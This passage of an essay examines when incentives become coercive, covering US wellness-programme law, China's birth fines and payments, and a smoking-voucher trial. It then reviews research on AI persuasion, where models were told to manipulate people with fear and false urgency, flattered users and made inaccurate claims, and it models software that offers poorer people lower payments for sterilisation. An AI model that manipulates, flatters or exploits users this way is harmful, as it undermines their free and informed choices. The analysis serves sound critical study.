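Many American employers run wellness programmes that ask workers to answer health questions or take medical tests, often in return for cheaper health insurance. Although a cholesterol test isn't a major life choice, these programmes are a rare example of regulators trying to set the dollar amount at which a financial incentive becomes coercive.

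Two federal laws, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), generally bar employers from demanding medical or genetic information unrelated to the job. Both allow wellness programmes to collect it if the worker takes part voluntarily, but neither defines "voluntary".

For years the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces both laws, said that a programme wasn't voluntary if employers rewarded workers for disclosing this information or penalised them for keeping it private. But in 2016 it allowed rewards or penalties of up to 30% of the cost of insuring one person, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued the EEOC.

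In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *AARP v. EEOC* (2017), Judge John Bates accepted that voluntariness is a "matter of degree" and that an agency is better placed than a court to choose a limit. He still ruled against the EEOC, because none of its three reasons for choosing 30% had anything to do with whether workers could freely refuse:

- **Consistency with another law.** The EEOC had borrowed the figure from rules on health insurance. Those rules limit how far insurers may charge people differently because of their health, and don't require wellness programmes to be voluntary. They also apply the 30% cap only to programmes that require people to meet a health target, and most programmes don't.
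- **Current insurance rates.** The agency admitted in court that it had no study of these rates or of how they affected workers' decisions.
- **Public comments.** The only letter it named came from the American Heart Association. The letter supported the 30% limit but conceded that it was "not entirely consistent with voluntary".

The judge also criticised the EEOC for ignoring income. In 2014, 30% of an average premium was around $1,800 a year, or roughly two months' rent. Disabled people have lower incomes on average, so the penalty might have fallen hardest on the people the ADA is meant to protect. An employer could also attach a second 30% penalty to information about a worker's spouse, and the EEOC hadn't considered the combined effect.

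The sums have grown since. According to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), the average premium for one person is $9,804, of which the worker pays $1,672. A 30% penalty would be about $2,941, so a worker who paid the average share and refused the tests would owe $4,613.

Bates ruled only that the EEOC had failed to justify the 30% limit, not that 30% was coercive. The court later struck out the limits with effect from January 2019. In January 2021 the agency proposed allowing only very small rewards, but it soon suspended the plan, according to SHRM, the human-resources association. *Discount Or Surcharge?* (2025), a guide by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, concludes that no percentage is legally safe under the ADA. Federal guidance in August 2026 relaxed the enforcement of some wellness rules, but Employment Law Worldview explains that these were the separate insurance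 rules, which Bates had said served a different purpose. Employers therefore have to keep their programmes voluntary without knowing how large an incentive would make them involuntary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported incentives in the AARP case, had complained that even the 2016 rules were too restrictive.

Yale University charged some unionised workers $25 a week, or $1,300 a year, if they or their spouses stayed out of a programme that included mammograms, colonoscopies and diabetes tests. Employees sued with the help of AARP's lawyers. Under a settlement approved in November 2022, Yale agreed to pay $1.29 million and drop the charge for four years, according to AARP (2022), so no court decided whether the charge was coercive. Yale said it had designed the programme with the unions and wanted to avoid expensive litigation. The unions' agreement matters, but a union can't consent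 to medical tests on behalf of individual members.

A current lawsuit raises almost the same question as the insurer's $500 discount or surcharge. Leanne Diment paid $83.56 a week for family cover through her employer, the marketing company Quad/Graphics. After she declined a screening, the price rose to $118.37. Her colleague Earl Famanas's premium more than tripled, from $15.11 to $48.97. The company says the higher prices are its normal ones, and that new members get a temporary discount to give them time to take the screening. The workers call the increase a penalty. In *Diment v. Quad/Graphics, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss the case, because whether the programme was voluntary depended on facts it hadn't yet heard.

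Under Wertheimer's approach, a judge would ask which price the workers had a right to. The ADA doesn't provide an independent answer, because it gives workers a right to keep their medical information private unless they disclose it voluntarily. The judge therefore has to decide whether the pressure was acceptable before deciding whether it violated their rights.

### China's fines and payments

China limited most couples to one child from around 1980 until the end of 2015, though many rural families and ethnic minorities could have more. Parents who exceeded their limit had to pay a "social maintenance fee", often several times the average annual local income. In 2014 officials ordered the film director Zhang Yimou and his wife to pay 7.48 million yuan, then about $1.2 million, for having three children. Zhang could afford the fee, but poorer parents could lose their savings, and public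 employees could also lose their jobs. Many children born outside the limit went without household registration, which they needed for school and health care.

Local officials had birth targets to meet, as Indian officials had sterilisation targets, and some did more than collect the fee, although its official name suggests only a charge for the public services that an extra child would use. In 2012 officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion in the seventh month of her pregnancy after her family failed to pay 40,000 yuan. The city government apologised and punished several of the officials.

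Since 1996, American immigration law has treated forced abortion or sterilisation as persecution that can qualify a person for asylum. In a 2007 decision, *Matter of T-Z-*, the Board of Immigration Appeals held that an abortion can be forced even without physical violence if refusing would bring severe enough harm, such as the loss of a job, housing or food. An ordinary fine might not qualify. The Board therefore has to consider how badly refusing would harm a particular family, which Bates thought the EEOC had failed to do.

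China abolished the fees in 2021, when it began allowing three children. The government now wants more births and pays for them. Under a national scheme announced in July 2025, parents receive 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three. Some cities pay far more. Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, offers 10,000 yuan for a first child, 50,000 for a second and 100,000 for a third, with the larger amounts spread over several years.

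A couple who don't have a child lose only the payment. The national payment is also too small to put much pressure on most people. The YuWa Population Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, estimated that raising a child to adulthood costs an average of 538,000 yuan, about 50 times as much as parents can receive. The scheme mainly makes life slightly easier for people who would have children anyway.

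China's switch from fines to payments gives people more freedom, but having a child is as irreversible as sterilisation, and the same state still controls people's jobs and permits. Women there have told journalists that officials phoned to ask when they planned to get pregnant. India's experience suggests that giving those officials birth quotas would be more dangerous than the payments.

### Shopping vouchers for pregnant smokers

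The best-known British incentive trial of this kind has attracted far less criticism. David Tappin and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2022) recruited 944 pregnant women who smoked and gave all of them access to the usual help with quitting. They also offered half of the women, chosen at random, up to £400 in shopping vouchers. These women could earn £50 for engaging with the service and setting a quit date, and the rest in stages if breath tests confirmed that they weren't smoking. Half of the money came late in pregnancy.

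| Group | Women not smoking late in pregnancy |
|---|---|
| Usual help plus vouchers | 126 of 471 (27%) |
| Usual help only | 58 of 470 (12%) |

The researchers confirmed these results with saliva or urine tests rather than relying on women's own reports. The vouchers more than doubled the quit rate, but most of the effect didn't last. Several months after birth, only 8% of the voucher group and 4% of the other group were still not smoking. Average birth weights were similar in the two groups, which is disappointing because the programme was partly meant to protect babies. Still, smoking in pregnancy raises the risk of miscarriage and stillbirth, and Britain's health-guidance body NICE recommends vouchers to help pregnant women quit.

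### Why are the vouchers acceptable?

The smoking trial shared several features that attract criticism in other programmes, so those features don't explain why it was judged differently. Its vouchers were worth more than Project Prevention's $300. The women were not well off, since smoking in pregnancy is much more common among poorer women in Britain. The trial also paid addicted people to change their behaviour when they might have felt guilty or anxious.

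| Programme | Offer | Cost of refusing | Who controlled the alternatives | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US welfare cases | Nothing new | Benefits or medical care | Doctors and officials | A federal court found coercion |
| Tennessee jail | 30 days off | Serving the original sentence | The judge making the offer | An appeals court let inmates sue, then the parties settled |
| Project Prevention | $300 | No payment | Mostly others | Critics, but no court |
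| Yale | Health tests | $25 a week | The employer | Settled without a ruling |
| China's fines | Nothing | Often years of income | The state | US asylum law treats the worst cases as persecution |
| China's payments | 3,600 yuan a year per young child | No payment | The state | No court |
| Pregnancy vouchers | Up to £400 | No vouchers | The health service, which helped either way | Ethics reviewers and NICE |

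A woman who refused the vouchers kept her midwife, her benefits and the free help with quitting. The welfare cases and China's fines, by contrast, took away things people already had or were entitled to. Some American employers try to change the same habit as the trial did by adding a surcharge to smokers' insurance premiums. A surcharge of $50 a month leaves someone who can't quit $600 a year poorer, while a pregnant woman who tried and failed to quit in the trial was no poorer than before.

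People who refused the smoking vouchers, Project Prevention's offer or the Tennessee judge's offer didn't lose anything they already had, so the consequences of refusing can't fully explain why the offers were judged differently. One difference is that a woman who quits smoking can start again. Many in the trial did, which was bad for their health but shows that the vouchers hadn't committed them to anything. Reversibility doesn't fully explain the difference either, because doctors could remove the implants in Tennessee. That offer was still objectionable because it came from a judge who controlled when the women went home.

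The payments also differed in whose purposes they served. Most smokers say they want to quit, so many of the women were being paid for something they already wanted to do for themselves and their babies. On Millum and Garnett's account, such an offer is less likely to subject people to somebody else's will. Harris and Benningfield mainly wanted certain people to have fewer children. Some of those people wanted the same thing, but neither programme depended on their wanting it.

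The insurer's $3,000 looks more like Project Prevention's offer than like the vouchers, but the insurer, unlike the charity, will still be deciding the member's claims next year. A promise that refusing won't affect her cover, made before the assistant mentions the money, would solve part of that problem, but it wouldn't help a member who believes the promise and can't pay her rent.

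## How far can a conversation with an AI move a personal decision?

Most of the programmes in India, the United States and China worked by changing what people would gain or lose. An AI adviser that controls no money, jobs or medical care can't do that, but it can change how people see their options. If the insurer dropped the $3,000 and had the assistant only recommend sterilisation, the member could say no and lose nothing. That wouldn't be coercion, though the assistant might be misleading or manipulating her.

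How worrying this is depends partly on how well such conversations persuade people. Researchers have tested them on tens of thousands of people, mostly with decisions far less serious than sterilisation.

### Do people follow an AI's advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, which was then one of the most widely used AI models.

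The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. In eight of them, participants discussed their choice of health, career or relationships with the model. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether the model could see the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control condition, participants talked about hobbies.

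Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the eight advice conditions reported that they had followed the advice. The chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies to the control group, and 59.5% of that group reported following them. Access to personal information raised the figure in the advice conditions from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two settings made no clear difference.

The study doesn't show that GPT-4o changed the decisions of three-quarters of these people, because it didn't measure what they would have done without the conversation. Someone advised to see a physiotherapist about her back may have been about to book one anyway. The control group doesn't solve this problem, because it got different advice. Following a suggestion about watercolours is also weak evidence that the same person would have left her job if advised to. The study also relied on people's own reports, and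 some may have said yes because they thought it was the right answer.

Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, with no clear sign that higher stakes made them more cautious. The researchers used AI models to grade how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how much time it would take. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

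This is a reason for concern, but most participants had raised fairly low-stakes problems, so "high stakes" here doesn't mean anything as serious as sterilisation. The researchers also didn't randomise the stakes, which they thought would be ethically very difficult. People who received high-stakes advice may have differed from the others, for instance by having already decided to change something.

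Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. A few weeks is too short to judge a career change, but people's readiness to take an AI's advice isn't good evidence that the advice helps them.

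The advice wasn't dangerous either, at least in this setting. A separate AI system checked every message and replaced those that looked harmful. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The researchers had also told everyone to treat the advice with caution, but most people evidently acted on it anyway.

### An AI with instructions to push one option

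GPT-4o had no stake in what those people decided, but the insurer's assistant would be working for a company with a stake in the user's decision. Akbulut and colleagues studied a situation closer to the insurer's, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health, and the researchers had secretly instructed the model to favour one side.

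In the health task, 3,189 people picked a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two invented supplements. One worked better but carried more risk. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning. The other was slower and had few side effects.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. Two groups talked to the model, which had the same hidden goal in both. The researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, with one group, and not to deceive anyone or invent information with the other. The third group read one-sided reviews and didn't use AI.

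| Outcome in the health task | AI told to manipulate | AI given only a hidden goal | One-sided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted supplement, among those who first preferred the other | 271 of 492 (55%) | 197 of 484 (41%) | 234 of 505 (46%) |
| Moved at least halfway to full support, among those neutral or already in favour | 333 of 567 (59%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 315 of 546 (58%) |
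| Asked to consult a health adviser | 227 of 1,059 (21%) | 228 of 1,079 (21%) | 214 of 1,051 (20%) |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial supply | 117 of 1,059 (11%) | 107 of 1,079 (10%) | 102 of 1,051 (10%) |

The AI instructed to manipulate people changed more minds than the reviews did, but neither version of the AI detectably affected what people did next. The version without those instructions was no better than the reviews at changing minds, and it was worse at strengthening preferences people already had.

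The reviews were a demanding comparison, however, because they also favoured one supplement. The table therefore shows what the AI added beyond a biased source, and a fair summary might have moved people less than the reviews did. Participants also paid for a trial of whichever supplement they had chosen, so their willingness to pay may reflect their enthusiasm for supplements as much as what the AI told them.

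The same model was much more effective in the investment task, so the health results are only somewhat reassuring. In the investment task, 65% of people who had preferred the other fund switched after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 35% of those who read one-sided analyst comments. More of them also staked a bonus on their choice (62% against 52%). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model stick closely to its instructions on health, and participants in the health task did find it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Another model, or the same one with different instructions, might be more persuasive.

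### Does more manipulation work better?

Akbulut and colleagues counted the AI adviser's manipulative remarks in the public-policy conversations, using another AI model to look for eight kinds, including appeals to guilt and pressure to conform.

The AI version instructed to manipulate people made manipulative remarks in 30.3% of its replies and the other version did so in 8.8%, but this made no clear difference to the outcome. About 40% of people who talked to the first version were willing to sign a petition, compared with 39% for the second and 34% for people who hadn't talked to an AI.

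Appeals to fear or guilt even seemed to backfire, as people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that included them. People were more likely to change their beliefs when the AI cast doubt on their sources of information or disparaged another group. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

The researchers counted these remarks only in the policy conversations, so it's unclear whether the same pattern holds for health, where the manipulative version did change more minds. Their automatic judge was also unreliable in borderline cases, and its ratings matched those of human raters only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples. Even a perfect count of these remarks wouldn't show how many people an assistant had influenced.

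### Facts or personal details?

The evidence so far suggests that, at least in politics, AI persuades people more by supplying a lot of facts than by using personal data to tailor arguments to each individual, which is what people often worry about. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group.

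A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence increased the shift to 10.6 points. Giving the model personal information, such as the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising the conversation added more than one point.

Many of the claims that made this persuasion seem rational were inaccurate. When one version of GPT-4o had instructions to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That is around ten inaccurate claims in a conversation of about nine minutes, which is too short for almost anyone to check all 25.

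The inaccuracy may be a by-product of saying so much. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it didn't become more persuasive. A company that trained its assistant only to get people to agree could therefore make it less truthful without meaning to.

The findings on personal details conflict. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others that found messages tailored to people's psychological profiles significantly more persuasive than generic ones. In Luettgau's experiment, personalisation raised advice-following by four percentage points, a modest gain but larger than the political results would suggest. These studies personalised different things and measured different outcomes, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

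Personal details may be more useful for advice than for political argument. The case for a new tax is much the same for everybody, but good advice about changing jobs depends on what job someone has and whether they have children to support. Good advice about contraception depends on personal circumstances too. An insurer may know about a member's pregnancies, prescriptions and unpaid bills, far more than the researchers gave their models. Luettgau and colleagues think their estimate may be too low for chatbots that remember many earlier conversations.

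### Changing minds and getting people to act

People can agree with an argument without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in the UK, that tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

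A persuasive conversation increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques added 23.7. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but it got extra signatures mainly from people who already did.

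If personal decisions work the same way, the insurer's assistant is unlikely to persuade a member who longs for children to be sterilised. It could much more easily get a member who has vaguely considered sterilisation for years to book the operation this week. That might help her if she had only been putting it off, but it might also lead her to make a permanent choice on a passing inclination. The petition study doesn't show which is more common, and the paper describes the actions it measured as relatively undemanding.

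*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* describes a trial with 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in China, where most families had to pay for the vaccine themselves. HPV, the human papillomavirus, can cause cervical cancer. The researchers randomly chose 90 of 180 school classes and gave the parents in them access to a chatbot for two weeks. In that time, 7.1% of those parents had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received usual care. Parents with the chatbot were also more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% compared with 17.6%).

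This is better evidence than a result about a supplement voucher, because the parents made a real medical decision that cost them money. The result also suggests that an AI conversation can lead people to a human expert instead of replacing one. But the comparison group got nothing new, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot was better than a good leaflet.

A later trial by Neil Sehgal and colleagues compared how a chatbot and ordinary public health materials affected parents' intention to vaccinate their children against HPV. It involved 1,297 parents in Canada, the US and Britain whose children hadn't had the vaccine, according to the Institut national du cancer's *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*, from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania,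 reports that the chatbot did no better than the materials. Its effect had faded by 45 days, while the effect of the materials lasted.

In the 2025 political experiments, by contrast, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message. The advantage of conversation may depend on the subject, or on how good the written alternative is, and health agencies have spent years improving their leaflets.

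### Advice that tells people they are right

Chatbots can also influence people without promoting anything, by agreeing with what they already think, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In every post chosen, readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

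In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved. Afterwards, people who had talked to the approving version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and more inclined to use the chatbot again.

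The experiment can't show how much of this difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, because it had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone later apologised. In another of their experiments, with imagined conflicts, people trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

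A sycophantic assistant would be a poor adviser on sterilisation even if it had no stake in the outcome. Suppose the member is 23, has just been through a bad break-up, and tells the assistant she is certain she will never want children. If the assistant praises her for knowing her own mind without asking whether she felt the same way a year ago, it has failed to give her the advice she came for, even though it hasn't pushed her towards anything new.

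However, flattery may not make people more likely to act. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between how sycophantic a conversation was overall and whether people followed the advice. But when they separated the components of sycophancy in a later, exploratory analysis, flattery was associated with following the advice more.

### What happens outside experiments

Experiments show what AI can do when researchers set up the conversation. To find out what happens in ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They used AI models to read the transcripts and look for three ways in which a conversation could distort someone's choices:

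- In reality distortion, a person may come to believe something false, such as that sterilisation is easy to undo.
- In value judgement distortion, a person lets the AI decide what is right or important, for example by asking whether it is selfish not to want children and treating the answer as final.
- In action distortion, a person hands over the action itself, for example by sending her partner a message about children that the AI wrote word for word.

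The researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, because they can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values or does next. A doctor's advice has the same potential, and whether it causes harm depends on how the doctor uses it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations with potential for severe reality distortion.

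The risk was much higher in conversations on personal subjects. When the researchers included moderate cases, they found some potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and below 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. An average over all conversations therefore greatly understates the risk for someone asking whether to leave a partner or have a child.

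Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people had acted on false beliefs, and in 0.018%, they regretted actions they had handed over to the AI. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and later felt the words weren't their own. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a decision don't go back and tell the chatbot.

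These users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves, often repeatedly, and accepted what they got. Few seem to have been pressured. Reality distortion most often happened because Claude agreed too readily with what they already believed, and rarely because it made things up.

Users also tended to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, of any of the three kinds, got a higher share of approving ratings than average. Ratings were below average where people had visibly regretted their actions, but above average where they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. High ratings therefore don't prove that the advice was good, and a company that trains its model on them could make the problem worse.

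The study covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, and the researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer. The AI model that classified the conversations came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so a one-level error could turn a mild case into a moderate one. The rates are rough estimates, but the difference between personal and technical subjects is large enough to trust more.

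### From supplements to sterilisation

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade someone to have an operation or a child. They show that a conversation can change what people believe and sometimes what they do, but we can't infer from them how often it would change a major life choice, or even whether the effect would be larger or smaller than the ones they measured.

An AI's influence could well be smaller on a decision about sterilisation than on a choice of sleeping tablet. A bad choice of tablet leaves someone groggy for a morning, so they have little reason to resist a recommendation. Most people who consider sterilisation have thought about children before, many will talk to a partner or a friend, and they have to see a surgeon first.

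But the effect could also be larger than in the experiments, which mostly used short conversations with paid volunteers. A real assistant might talk to the same person every day for months and remember what she said about her marriage. In the Claude conversations, signs of actual harm were more common when users were vulnerable or treated the chatbot as an authority. Someone who is ill, frightened or behind on her rent may fit both descriptions, and such people are hard to study safely.

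An experiment in which an AI pushed randomly chosen people towards sterilisation would settle how far a conversation can move a personal decision, but running it would be wrong. Akbulut and colleagues used invented supplements for a similar reason.

The existing trials are more informative about the early steps of a major life choice, which are usually small and reversible, such as asking a question or booking an appointment. AI conversations have increased actions of that kind, so it is reasonable to expect that the insurer's assistant could get more members to book a consultation about sterilisation. There is much less reason to assume that operations would rise by the same proportion, since some of those members would change their minds at the clinic.

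Even a small effect could matter, because one assistant can talk to so many people. If it recommended sterilisation to 100,000 members and persuaded one in 500 of them to have an operation they would otherwise have refused, 200 more people would be sterilised. An experiment with about 1,000 people in each group, like the supplement task, would almost certainly miss a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Finding no significant change in behaviour in a trial of that size therefore rules out a large effect, but not one this small.

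Persuasion also tends to wear off. A month after the 2025 political conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the change in people's opinions remained, and the HPV chatbot's effect on parents' intentions had faded by 45 days. This is reassuring for a petition or a supplement, because people can act on their old view next time. But if the member has the operation two weeks after the conversation, her old view may return too late for her to act on it.

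## What changes when AI chooses the reward and makes the offer?

An insurer's AI that can only talk to a member about sterilisation has to rely on persuasion. If it could also decide how much to pay her, it could look for the smallest sum she would accept and describe the operation in whatever way made her more likely to agree. Nobody has reported an insurer setting payments for sterilisation this way, but delivery and ride-hailing companies already use software to set rewards for their workers, and the method doesn't depend on what people are paid to do.

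### How software learns what to offer

Suppose the insurer drops its flat $3,000 and lets software set a separate payment for each member. The software repeats five steps:

1. It gathers what the insurer knows about a member, such as her age, medical claims and late payments.
2. It predicts how likely she is to accept each payment it could offer.
3. It offers the payment with the highest expected gain for the insurer.
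4. It records whether she accepts.
5. It updates its predictions before it deals with the next member.

The rule in step 3 is to choose the payment *r* that maximises

P(accept, given the person and *r*) × (*V* − *r*)

Here *V* is what the insurer gains from the operation before paying her, and *P* is the probability that she accepts. A larger payment makes her more likely to accept but leaves the insurer with less if she does.

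Computer scientists call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines it as a problem in which the system's choice affects its immediate payoff but not the situation it faces next.

Each member gives only one answer, so if she accepts $500, the software has no data on whether she would have accepted $400. It has to experiment by sometimes offering payments that don't currently look best. *DISCO* (2024), which describes a system for personalised customer discounts, mentions a common method for this called Thompson sampling. It tries each option about as often as that option seems likely to be the best.

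If six of the first ten members with overdue bills accept $500, the software estimates that such members have a 60% chance of accepting. If the eleventh refuses, the estimate falls to six in eleven, or about 55%. These steps don't measure whether the operation was good for anyone, so a member who regrets it ten years later still counts as a success.

Incentive programs with worthy aims can also favor lower payments. *Dynamic Incentive Allocation for City-scale Deep Decarbonization* (2025) proposes using survey answers to decide which low-carbon package and subsidy to offer each type of household. An offer scores the estimated carbon saving divided by the subsidy if the household accepts, and zero if it refuses. Halving the subsidy therefore doubles the score if the household still accepts.

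### The same operation at two prices

Suppose each sterilisation now saves the insurer only $2,000, and the software can offer members either $500 or $1,500. One member is behind on her rent and another has savings.

| Member | Payment | Chance she accepts | Insurer's gain if she accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind on rent | $500 | 60% | $1,500 | $900 |
| Behind on rent | $1,500 | 70% | $500 | $350 |
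| Has savings | $500 | 10% | $1,500 | $150 |
| Has savings | $1,500 | 50% | $500 | $250 |

The software offers $500 to the member behind on her rent and $1,500 to the member with savings. Raising the poorer member's offer to $1,500 would persuade only ten more of every 100 people like her, and the insurer would have to pay an extra $1,000 to each of the 60 who would have accepted $500. If the software later tried $300 and found that 55% of such members accepted, its expected gain would rise to $935 and it would lower the offer again.

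Nobody has to tell the software to look for poverty. It only has to find that people with overdue bills accept less.

Requiring the insurer to offer everyone the same payment may not help the poorer member. If the insurer has equal numbers of both kinds of member, its most profitable single payment is $500. The poorer member would get the same as before, and the woman with savings would get $1,000 less. A single payment of $1,500 becomes more profitable only when fewer than about 15% of members are behind on their rent. In that case, personal pricing gives each of those members $1,000 less than a single payment would.

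The $500 offer may be exploitation, but the unequal payments don't prove it. Both women would give up the same thing and save the insurer the same amount, yet one is offered a third as much because she is less able to refuse. Her case resembles that of Locke's ship's captain, who is charged more for an anchor because he is in distress. But $500 could be just as unfair if everyone got it, and the software can't distinguish need from desire. A member with plenty of savings who told her doctor last year that she wanted to be sterilised would also be likely to accept $500. She would get the same low offer, even though the insurer wouldn't be taking advantage of any weakness in her position.

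Subjection differs from exploitation because it depends on a member's alternatives, not on the size of the payment. If the insurer offered $1,500, it might no longer be exploiting the member who is behind on her rent, but she would be just as subject to its purposes. A loan from her sister would end the subjection, though $500 would still not be a fair price. The woman who already wanted the operation is neither exploited nor subjected. On Wertheimer's account, all three can give valid consent unless the law or their contracts entitle them to equal offers.

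The software could also choose when to make the offer. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that vulnerability changes with a person's situation, so someone who isn't vulnerable in January may be by March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or a lost job. They want AI systems to notice signs of this and respond with more care. Reward-setting software could use the same signs to pay less. The woman with savings would be offered $1,500 in January but, if she lost her job and fell behind on her rent, $500 in March. A system that maximised the insurer's savings over a whole year might delay the offer until she lost her job. A contextual bandit wouldn't delay it for that reason, because it ignores how today's choice affects tomorrow's situation.

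### Rewards that software already sets

Most of the public evidence on software that sets rewards comes from gig work. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ong, Freund and Crapis, 2021) describes how Lyft pays drivers to move to areas that are short of cars. The bonuses respond to that shortage, not to a driver's need for money. Lyft introduced the system in all 320 of its cities, where it generated millions of bonuses for hundreds of thousands of drivers. *Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains how Uber has used machine learning to help divide its budget for driver incentives between cities.

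The Chinese delivery company Meituan uses a method closer to the insurer's. *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes bonuses such as an extra reward for completing 40 deliveries in a week and a larger one for 55. A bonus produces no extra work if the rider would reach the target anyway, and riders ignore targets that are far out of reach, so the planner tries to set the target just above a rider's usual output. The system predicts each rider's deliveries, sorts riders into a few groups by recent activity, and estimates how each group would respond to different bonuses. It then divides a fixed budget between the groups.

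Wu and colleagues tested the system on past records from 3,000 riders and on simulated responses, so the results don't show how real riders would react. A rider who ignores the bonus still gets paid for each order. But because the targets are based on recent deliveries, a rider who works harder this month may have to work even harder to earn next month's bonus.

Ordinary pay can be personalised too. In 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in Britain, which separates what a driver earns on a trip from what the passenger pays. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 1.5 million trips from 258 drivers who had used their legal right to see it. Among the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more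 than half. One driver said they had all agreed to the new system because "we do not have any other option".

This doesn't show that Uber pays needy drivers less. The company discloses only some of the factors behind its prices, so outsiders can't rule it out. If the software paid the least to the drivers most willing to accept, one might expect those who accepted the most jobs to have lost the most. Binns and colleagues found a slight tendency in the opposite direction, but this is weak evidence, because drivers who get better offers will accept more of them.

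*Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024), a study of Chicago drivers, found that hourly earnings varied with race and with whether drivers had health insurance. It couldn't establish discrimination, and it suggests that biased customer ratings could produce a racial gap in earnings even if the pricing software never used race.

These methods are spreading to more kinds of work and using more kinds of data. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that companies now use algorithms to manage workers in cleaning, care and translation. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) warns in *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* that data brokers' scores, based on information unrelated to the job, can influence decisions about pay and shifts.

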